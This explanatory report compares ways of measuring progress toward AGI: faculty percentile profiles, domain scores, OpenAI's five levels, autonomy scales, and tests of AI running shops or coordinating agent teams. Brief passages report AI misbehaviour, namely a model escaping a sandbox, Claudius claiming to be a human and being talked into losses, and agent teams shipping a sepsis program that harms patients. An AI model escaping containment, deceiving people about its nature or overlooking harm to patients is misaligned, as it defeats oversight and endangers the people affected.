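Google DeepMind's newer proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), replaces the open-ended set of tasks with ten mental faculties that psychology and neuroscience suggest are important for intelligent behaviour. Morris and Legg are among its co-authors.

Eight of the ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Each faculty includes narrower abilities, such as, within memory, remembering to do something later, like buying milk when you get to the shop. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness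 in any faculty will be unable to do some things that most people can.

Google DeepMind's protocol has three steps. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private, so that no model can have seen the answers in training, and an independent party audits both the tasks and the results. Next, the testers give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty, which produces a profile of ten percentiles.

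The sample is meant to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. For most of these faculties, that makes more sense than a sample of skilled adults, because abilities such as attention aren't specific to any profession. But it sets a low bar for specialist knowledge, which the framework counts as part of memory. A model that scores higher on a law test than 99% of high-school graduates may still score lower than a newly qualified solicitor.

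The framework is also stricter than the grid because doing well on most faculties isn't enough. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that scores below the sample's median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. A system that scores above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many situations.

Few people would meet that second standard. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but even if the scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten.

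A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. A thousand randomly chosen adults probably wouldn't include a single leading mathematician. The highest score in the sample would be a tougher standard, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate, and one exceptional volunteer could raise the standard a lot.

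The paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones, since many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. The announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), lists the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google DeepMind offered outside researchers $200,000 in prizes for designing tests of these faculties.

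Testers also have to decide what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole product, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. But if a model can search the web during a history test, the test measures its search skills rather than its memory. The software around a model can also make its score much higher or lower. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

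Burnell and colleagues don't intend the profile to replace tests of real work, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in practice. A law firm might infer from a weak memory score that a model could forget a filing deadline, but it would still have to try the model on a case to learn whether the model could handle one.

### A profile without percentiles

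*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also divides intelligence into ten parts, but it doesn't rank systems against a sample of people. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and proficiency of its mental abilities. The ten parts come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

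Each domain is worth 10 points, and most divide into smaller tests worth a point or two. For example, knowledge of history is worth 2 points and simple reaction time is worth 1. A system with an "AGI Score" of 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
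| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's score of 57% means that it earned 57 of the 100 points available on a fixed set of criteria, not that it outperforms 57% of adults. Hendrycks and colleagues add that 100% represents a person who has mastered every area tested, not just anyone with a college degree.

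The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide this weakness by giving a model a very long text, such as all the code in a project. The model then appears to remember the project, but this approach takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

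A system could score 90% and still have no long-term memory, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile of domain scores along with the total. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to about 44%.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds to this definition by arguing that an extreme weakness in one domain impairs the whole system. One way to reflect that is to multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root, which gives GPT-5 a score of zero. That seems too harsh for a model so many people found useful, but a simple sum is too forgiving.

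*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates this definition highly for its tested psychological theory and precise comparison group. But it also finds that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it at each step. Two systems could therefore have the same score even if one needed constant direction and the other didn't.

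Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that their score doesn't directly predict automation. Like Morris and colleagues, they reject economic value as a definition of AGI. They point out that the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being intelligent in any general sense.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models had come out. Shortly after their paper appeared, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) predicted in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that ordinary research and engineering would gain most of the points that AI systems still lacked. In the same essay Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

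### What percentiles can't show

The grid has no agreed list of tasks. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd contrasts its vague "wide range" of tasks with the ten explicit domains that Hendrycks and colleagues chose. The choice of tasks can decide the rating. If two more kinds of essay, both at the 92nd percentile, replaced the card game and the client's preferences in the worked example, the system would reach the 50th percentile on nine tasks out of ten. It would then be rated Competent even under the strictest rule in the example.

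Morris and colleagues haven't settled which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent despite gaps in their abilities. Nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, so they propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. If a system continues to pass most of them, any undiscovered failures are probably too unusual to matter in practice.

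That is a reasonable way to catch a system that has only learned the test, but it makes ratings hard to compare over time. Testers will naturally add tasks that current systems fail, so an unchanged model rated Competent in March could be rated Emerging by September because the benchmark got harder.

A rank also doesn't show how large a gap is. Suppose every bookkeeper in a sample makes between 10 and 12 errors per 10,000 entries. A system that makes 13 errors would rank below all of them, and so would one that makes 500, but only the second would ruin a client's accounts. Similarly, the AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, but that percentage doesn't show how many fewer.

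Burnell and colleagues suggest combining results from many tasks using item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates a test-taker's ability from which questions they get right and how hard those questions are. It puts people and AI systems on a common scale that shows how far apart they are, not just how they rank. It would therefore also distinguish the system that makes 13 errors from the one that makes 500.

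Percentile ranks are least informative at the top. A system that makes 9 errors per 10,000 entries and one that makes none both outperform every bookkeeper in the sample, so they get the same rank. On the grid, the chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero are both Superhuman, even though AlphaZero decisively beat the Stockfish of its day. In mathematics, where AI has now solved problems that no one had been able to solve, percentiles can no longer measure further progress. Morris and colleagues allow for abilities beyond the human range, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, but they put all of these in Level 5 too. The level therefore covers more abilities but still doesn't separate better systems from worse ones within it.

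Percentiles also require a group of people who do the task. Burnell and colleagues note that AI systems have some abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers, and defer the question of how to include them to future versions of the framework. Morris and colleagues instead say that a system able to do something no human can do outperforms all humans by definition.

That works for talking to whales, but it fails for work that people do only in groups. No one can run an airline alone, so by this definition a system that ran one badly, with late flights and lost luggage, would be Superhuman at it. It would make more sense to compare the system with other airlines, but DeepMind compares systems only with individual people.

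## Do the five levels come in order, and is autonomy one of them?

Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 suggests that systems reach them in that order. Soon after OpenAI's levels became public in 2024, critics objected that the company had given no evidence for this order. They argued that the levels describe separate uses of AI, or separate outcomes of its development, and that none is a step toward the next.

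Human workers' abilities don't follow the order of the levels. Many people can work alone on a job for a week (Level 3) but couldn't solve a doctorate-level problem in any science (Level 2). Many grocery shops and taxi companies run well even though nobody there has a doctorate or has invented anything. So a developer might build an agent that is poor at hard problems, an innovator that can't work alone for days, or an automated company that produces no new ideas.

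The critics also complained that the upper levels describe superintelligence, although OpenAI was supposed to be measuring progress toward human-level AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as one that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general fields. It might do so by thinking faster, thinking better, or combining many smaller intelligences, and Level 5 sounds like the last of these.

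This complaint is weaker than the one about the order. Software that ran a taxi company as well as its current managers do wouldn't greatly outperform anyone. But no single person can do all the work of a company, so a Level 5 system would be well past the threshold for AGI under many definitions.

### The case for the order

The best argument for the order is that it describes when each kind of product becomes dependable, and that each level provides abilities the next one needs. An agent has to understand what its user wants, which takes conversation, and then choose hundreds of steps, which takes reasoning. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right and can't notice its own mistakes. It will finish a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 90% of the time. An improvement in reasoning that hardly changes exam scores can therefore turn an unreliable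 agent into a useful one, which fits Altman's remark that Level 2 leads to Level 3 fairly quickly.

The products also came out in roughly the order of the levels: ChatGPT in 2022, o1 in 2024, Operator in 2025 and the major proofs in 2026. But under the loosest wording of Level 4, the airfoil program built on o1 qualified months before Operator came out.

Some evidence, on a much smaller scale, suggests that skills build on each other. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked when language models learned a range of simple tasks during training. Different models learned them in a similar order, starting with tasks such as changing a word to capitals and reaching translation later. Of the 76 tasks that combined simpler ones, 54 emerged no earlier than their parts. In the other 22, a model could do the combination before it could reliably do at least one of the parts, so this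 order is only a tendency. The order in which models learned tasks also varied much more between models when the researchers set the pass mark relative to each model's own best score.

Even if each level does build on abilities from the one before, those abilities may not need to be very strong. An agent that books couriers all week needs some reasoning, but less than a doctorate requires.

### Testing the ladder

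Social scientists have a standard way to test whether levels come in order, called a Guttman scale after the sociologist Louis Guttman. On such a scale, anyone who passes a harder item also passes all the easier ones. School arithmetic comes close, because pupils who can do long division can nearly always multiply and add. If a pupil passes three items, a teacher can tell from the number alone which three.

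The same test works for AI systems. The table below uses Bloomberg's wording of the levels and counts a system as an agent only if it can work for several days without supervision. It also assumes that none of the three real models can do the work of an organisation. The last three rows are invented for illustration.

| System | 1. Chatbot | 2. Reasoner | 3. Agent | 4. Innovator | 5. Organisation | Reversals |
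|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| o1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Dependable agent (invented) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Office clerk (invented) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Taxi company (invented) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |

The last column gives the number of entries that would have to change for the row to fit the ladder. The total is three out of 30, so the other 27 entries, or 90%, fit the ladder. Statisticians call this share the coefficient of reproducibility.

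Using the ladder to predict the entries gets 27 of 30 right, or 90%, even though half the rows break the rule. Guessing the most common answer in each column, without the ladder, would get 23 right. The ladder therefore reduces the number of errors from seven to three, or by 57%. This proportion, 0.57, is the coefficient of scalability.

*Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* gives the usual standards as a reproducibility above 0.90 and a scalability well above 0.60, so the table just misses both. In *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, from California State University, Northridge, ten people answer five questions with five errors. The reproducibility is again 0.90, but guessing the most common answers gets only 60% right, so the scalability is a respectable 0.75.

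One debatable entry can change whether the table passes. If supervised work counts, GPT-6 Astra is an agent and its row fits the order of the levels. Reproducibility then rises to 0.93 and scalability to 0.67, so the table passes, though only narrowly on scalability.

The three real models would also fit perfectly if Levels 3 and 4 swapped places. Whenever each new model can do everything the previous one could, the results fit some order of levels perfectly, but that is only the order in which one company reached them. A better test would compare developers with different priorities to see whether they all reached the levels in the same order.

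### Do theorem-proving systems break the ladder?

GPT-6 Astra looks like a clear reversal of the levels' order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the test's hardest problems, and says the model has already helped to solve long-open problems. OpenAI also says the model can fill in online forms and update customer records, but it scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

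Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, since a test designer can make either test harder. The result is odd because hardly anyone can solve the FrontierMath problems, while millions of office workers use a computer all day. It is normal for an AI system to do advanced mathematics but need someone to check its routine paperwork, a combination that would be unusual in a mathematician.

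Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. People learn skills in a familiar order, so we expect anyone with an advanced skill to have the basic ones. AI systems learn from different material, and developers can train them most intensively where a computer can check the answers, as it can in mathematics. How hard a skill is for people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for AI systems.

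Jaggedness can appear even within one subject. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (2024) paired each hard question with an easier one and estimated how often a model that answered the hard question also answered the easier one correctly. If abilities came strictly in order, it always would. GPT-4, the oldest model discussed here, sometimes solved the harder question but failed the easier one.

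Still, a model that is strong in one area is usually strong in others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models, using a correlation that is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73, and it was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. But this doesn't show which ability comes first, so it doesn't support OpenAI's order in particular.

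Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one general dimension explains about half the variation in scores. A second, much weaker dimension separates models that are good at agentic tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agentic end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end were all OpenAI models. If that pattern is real, Anthropic's models were closer to Level 3 and OpenAI's to the mathematical side of Level 4, so the order of the levels depends partly on what a company chooses to work on. However, the second dimension was only borderline significant, and Anthropic has since produced its own proof of VP ≠ VNP.

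Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar in both. A fixed order of levels is more plausible in the deep world, while in the contingent world a company could skip a level by not paying for it. Researchers also disagree about how many underlying abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement to changing sets of models and overly narrow collections of tests.

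The agents that found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof further complicate GPT-6 Astra's row, because they worked for 88 hours, or more than three and a half days. Within mathematics, OpenAI's systems arguably reach Level 3 as well as Level 4. The reversal appears only when the evidence for innovation comes from one field and the evidence for dependability comes from another. A separate ladder for each field might have fewer reversals, but it would no longer give a single level for the whole system.

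### DeepMind's levels of autonomy

"Agents" is also an odd name for a level of ability, because it describes how much a system does on its own. In Google DeepMind's scheme, Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from ability, on six levels that describe how people and AI share the work.

| Autonomy level | How they share the work | Example | AI likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|---|
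| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1. Tool | The person is in control and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | The two work as equals and coordinate their goals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
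| 4. Expert | The AI leads, with human guidance or help on parts of the task | Making scientific discoveries | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that acts alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

A general system can take on a role earlier than its overall rating suggests. For example, an Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at summarising documents, which is enough for it to act as a consultant on that task.

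Morris and colleagues argue that capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people should use. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, an examiner will still want a learner to take the driving test in a car the learner has to drive. People may also choose to give an AI system less autonomy for safety, for education or because they enjoy doing the task.

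The argument is convincing about why people might grant a capable system less autonomy than it could handle. "Unlocks" is less accurate in the other direction, because people can also give a system more autonomy than it can handle. The last column of the table is therefore better read as a forecast of when each arrangement will work well. Morris and colleagues also expect a Level 5 agent to know when to consult a person, so their highest level requires good judgement as well as freedom to act.

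### Autonomy as a choice

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three ways to measure autonomy: by the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. DeepMind's levels are based on the agent's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on the user's role and defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement.

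They illustrate each of their five levels with the same agent, model and tools, and with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports when asked |
| 2. Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's work or take over |
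| 3. Consultant | The agent leads, but asks the user about her preferences and which topics to explore |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks only for things like passwords or permission for important actions |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or press an emergency off-switch |

The agent is equally capable in every row. The highest level is also quite different from DeepMind's, since a Level 5 agent here has no way to consult its user. Feng and colleagues doubt that such agents would usually be worth the risk, but suggest possible exceptions, such as work inside a sealed simulation.

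They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, an agent's capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it can run unsupervised in the background all day. A much more powerful agent that asks its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

Under this scheme, OpenAI's Operator is at Level 2, where the user is a collaborator, although it meets the shortest definition of OpenAI's own Level 3.

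Bloomberg's description of Level 3, a system that "can" work for several days on a user's behalf, is ambiguous because "can" might mean that the system is able to do the work or that somebody lets it. Suppose two law firms buy the same model. One lets it work on a case file all weekend, while the other requires a lawyer to approve every step. If Level 3 describes ability, the model is at the same level in both firms. If it describes what the model does without a person, only the first firm has a Level 3 agent. When OpenAI paused its most capable models in September 2026 after one escaped a sandbox, it withdrew their permission to act without reducing their ability.

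People who manage the risks of AI often need to know what a system is permitted to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines autonomy as authority, including the authority to carry out a task, to start one and to break one into parts. The same system can therefore have different levels of autonomy on different tasks.

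But whether an agent needs permission is a poor measure of danger on its own. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user to click "approve" first. Only the first agent would pass a test of unaided work, but the risks are similar because a careless user will click "approve".

Their proposed test shows how hard it is to separate autonomy from ability in practice. Testers first run the agent without help, then gradually increase a user's involvement until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The less help it needs, the higher its level. An agent that completes 46% of its tasks alone would be at Level 5 if the required rate were 40%, but at a lower level if it were 90%. An agent given a smarter model would need less help, so its level could rise even if its developers hadn't changed how often it is supposed to consult people.

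### A scale with numeric gates

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) tries to solve these problems by replacing verbal levels with numbers. The title refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they could use. Chojecki's scale ranks AI systems by scoring them from 0 to 1 on each of ten axes, including autonomy, generality, planning, memory, self-revision (the system improving itself) and coordination with other agents. A weighted geometric mean combines the scores, so a zero on any axis makes the total zero.

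Each level has minimum scores, or gates, on several axes. "Baby AGI", one level below full AGI, requires at least 0.75 for autonomy, 0.7 for planning and 0.4 for self-revision. Full AGI requires 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. A system also has to pass practical tests. In one, it must keep at least 80% of its total score for seven days while the software around it changes and nobody repairs it. In another, it must find and install a new tool, and the resulting improvement must disappear when testers remove the tool. These are good tests because they require the system to cope with change and check that the tool caused the improvement.

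The autonomy score is the number of actions a system takes without interruption, up to a cap, averaged over tasks. In an example with made-up data, a scripted office bot scores 0.98 for autonomy but 0.03 for planning, while a far more capable system that directs a team of agents scores 0.73 for autonomy and 0.66 for planning. Separate scores distinguish how freely a system acts from how capable it is, which OpenAI's "Agents" level can't do. But the bottom level of the scale requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted work, while full AGI requires only 0.90, so a system could move up the scale as its autonomy score fell.

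The thresholds have little justification. Chojecki calls them defaults that each field may tighten, and gives no data showing why Baby AGI should need 0.7 for planning instead of 0.6. The threshold for the rate of self-improvement is a positive number that testers announce in advance.

The scores also depend on two reference points that the testers choose, one for a basic system and one for a target such as a team of experts. Suppose a system's raw planning score is 0.62 and the basic system's is 0.2. If the target is 0.8, the final score is (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.70, which is enough for Baby AGI. If the target is 1.0, the final score is 0.53, and the same system qualifies only for the level below.

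Chojecki's paper describes a set of tests but leaves building them to future work, so no real system has taken them. The paper's made-up results also don't follow its formula, under which a zero on any axis makes the total zero. The scripted bot scores zero on two axes but is listed with a total of 0.13, and a more capable language-model agent scores zero for self-revision but has a total of 0.40.

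The paper also proves that a Baby AGI will become superintelligent in a finite time if certain conditions hold. One condition is that every score below its threshold keeps rising at no less than some fixed rate. A score that rises like that will eventually pass any threshold, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that real systems will become superintelligent.

Chojecki's "delegability frontier" is a more useful idea. This curve shows the best quality of work a system can achieve with a given amount of human help. A law firm could use it to see that a model drafts acceptable contracts with two corrections from a lawyer but not without any. If a newer model needed no corrections, the curve would show the progress, whether or not the firm let the model work alone.

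## What would it take for AI to do the work of an organisation?

OpenAI defines Level 5 as "AI that can do the work of an organization". The definition doesn't specify whether that organisation is a bakery with two employees or a national railway, or how well and for how long the AI has to do the work. *The 5 steps OpenAI thinks will lead to AI building and running companies* (Griffin, 2024) describes Level 5 as the work of "an entire organization", which would exclude a system that did all the work except dealing with the tax office.

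The wording also doesn't specify what AI would replace. In a travel agency with 30 employees, a single AI system might take over everything they do, from answering the phones to keeping the accounts. Many AI agents might instead divide the work and coordinate, as the employees did. Or a person might own the agency while AI runs it, deciding what to sell, what to charge and whom to hire.

An agency could meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others. If the owner replaces all 30 employees with AI but still makes every decision herself, AI does the staff's work without running the agency. If AI makes the decisions and hires people as tour guides, it runs the agency but doesn't do all of the work.

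### What organisations do besides tasks

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people can buy what they need on the market. He answered that using a market has costs, because someone has to find suppliers, agree on prices, write contracts and check that the work gets done. When these costs are high enough, it is cheaper to bring the work inside one firm and have a manager direct it. *Why Should Managers Exist?* (Benny, 2026) applies this argument to AI. AI agents could make the searching and bargaining much cheaper, so a future travel agency might buy in services that its own staff provide today, which would reduce what counts as "the work of an organisation".

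Firms also do things that wouldn't appear on a list of their employees' tasks. They set goals, divide up the work and check the results. They keep records for years, so they can correctly answer a customer who complains about an old booking. They sign leases and contracts, and they pay when their mistakes hurt somebody.

In *Part Three*, Diana (2026) argues that departments and reporting lines also carry context and accountability, and help people develop judgement. One of his examples is a small business applying for a loan. One provider may check the owner's identity, another may supply the transaction data, and a model may assess the risk. Even if each part works as intended, the lender may wrongly refuse the loan, and somebody has to be able to find out why and reverse the decision.

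### Simulated companies and real shops

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) tests whether AI agents can do the tasks of a firm's staff. It simulates a software company with internal websites for managing projects, storing code and sharing files. Language models play the other employees, and the agent can message them for help or information. The 175 tasks cover software engineering, project management, human resources, finance and administration (*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows*, 2025). Each task has several checkpoints, so an agent that finishes only part of it gets partial credit (*TheMCPCompany*, 2025).

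In a later revision of the paper, the best agent completed 30% of the tasks on its own. Models have improved a lot since then, but even a score of 100% wouldn't amount to Level 5, because each task is defined in advance and has a script to check the result. No agent has to decide what the company should sell or notice that it is running out of money.

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests more of those abilities by having an agent manage a simulated vending machine business over a long period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run. In its shortest run, it failed to stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and then emailed notice that the business was closing. When the simulation continued, it sent another email headed "Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination". A person might also lose track of a delivery, but would be unlikely to close the business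 because of it.

*AutoVend* (2026) gives agents a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse. Stock earns nothing until it reaches a machine, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a program that managed stock by fixed rules. An owner would have been better off with the simpler program in those four cases, so an AI-run business has to outperform simple software as well as match people.

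Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that Claudius also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

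The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and added sites in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable but that people could still manipulate the AI, which also made legal errors. AllMind's *Project Vend*, a short summary, lists new tools for tracking customers and stock, an agent that made merchandise and another that acted as chief executive. The website CalcSnippets repeats an Anthropic figure that discounts fell by about 80% after the chief executive agent was added. Because the models and tools also improved, it is hard to tell how much of the profit came from adding that agent.

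*Project Deal* describes another Anthropic experiment, in which agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of the company's staff. There were four versions of the market, one of which led to real exchanges of goods. Once trading began, the agents haggled and closed deals without asking anyone to approve them. This shows that agents can negotiate a sale, but the employees still owned the goods.

In August 2025 Elon Musk said that his AI company, xAI, would build a "purely AI software company" called Macrohard. He reasoned that AI should be able to simulate a firm that makes no physical products. The announcement isn't evidence that AI can run such a firm.

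### Large teams of agents on one project

The best evidence that many agents can coordinate comes from mathematics. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways of rotating a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification lists them all. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

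Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The agents translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into about 43.1 million lines of Lean, or 1.8 million lines a day. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, name 31 human contributors and publish the initial blueprint they gave the agents. According to a Chinese press report, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the project had 108 milestones, divided into about 380 smaller tasks.

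The work exposed 34 significant departures from the published proof that the team had to resolve. Huxiu reports that the most serious involved an important claim in a 1986 argument that was false. Axiom's team consulted the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon and repaired the argument with a new theorem. Agents and a proof checker checked every line, but the repair also depended on people who had spent their careers on the subject.

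Anthropic used fewer people for its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Martin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean under the direction of one researcher. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this with Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it and shows which are ready to work on.

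Martin and colleagues later repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me and with no researcher steering them. One agent led and the other 999 helped. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The agents took 28.7 hours, generated a third as much text as in the earlier run and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

But the second run had a head start. The agents received a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. The software also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going. Nobody told the agents how to prove the theorem, but people had done much of the planning that a manager would do at the start of a project.

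The table below combines the formalisation projects with Anthropic's shop and market experiments.

| Function | What agents did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Made day-to-day business decisions in the shop | The choice of theorems and the decision to open a shop |
| Dividing work | The lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers | The blueprint for the classification, the list of 60 statements and the team's hierarchy |
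| Checking work | Tested their own proofs in Lean and exposed flaws in published arguments | The checking system and expert advice on how to repair a serious flaw |
| Keeping records | Recorded tasks, notes and finished work | The shared database or platform |
| Making contracts | Agreed sales without approval | The goods and the owners on whose behalf the agents traded |
| Answering for harm | None of it | The companies behind the experiments |

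Formal mathematics is also unusually easy to organise. People can state the goal exactly, different agents can prove different parts, and Lean rejects a faulty proof no matter which agent wrote it. A travel agency has no program that can reject a bad holiday before a customer goes on it. The mathematical projects ended within a month, so they don't test whether agents can keep useful records for years.

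### What goes wrong in teams

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, argue that economic transformation depends on both how skilled agents are and how well they coordinate. A test of one agent alone can't measure coordination. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and responses. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

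Even agents with a shared goal can overlook a problem that one of them would have caught alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

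No program could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the test had sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases required treating at least 27 patients, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. A program that stayed within budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases.

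More capable models don't reliably make safer teams. Teams using Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than a single agent did, a gap of 59 percentage points. For the two weakest models, the gap was between 1 and 5 points. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

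In the agents' transcripts, Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams less often tested the whole program, less often discovered that it would harm patients and, when they did, less often tried to fix it. This suggests that the teams were not simply choosing to save money, although the task forced a trade-off. Each coder had one part to write, and the danger to patients was visible only when someone ran all the parts together. This is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in people, where everyone can see a problem but each person leaves it to somebody else.

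Across the models, a single agent scored 24 percentage points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. But on the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in only one model.

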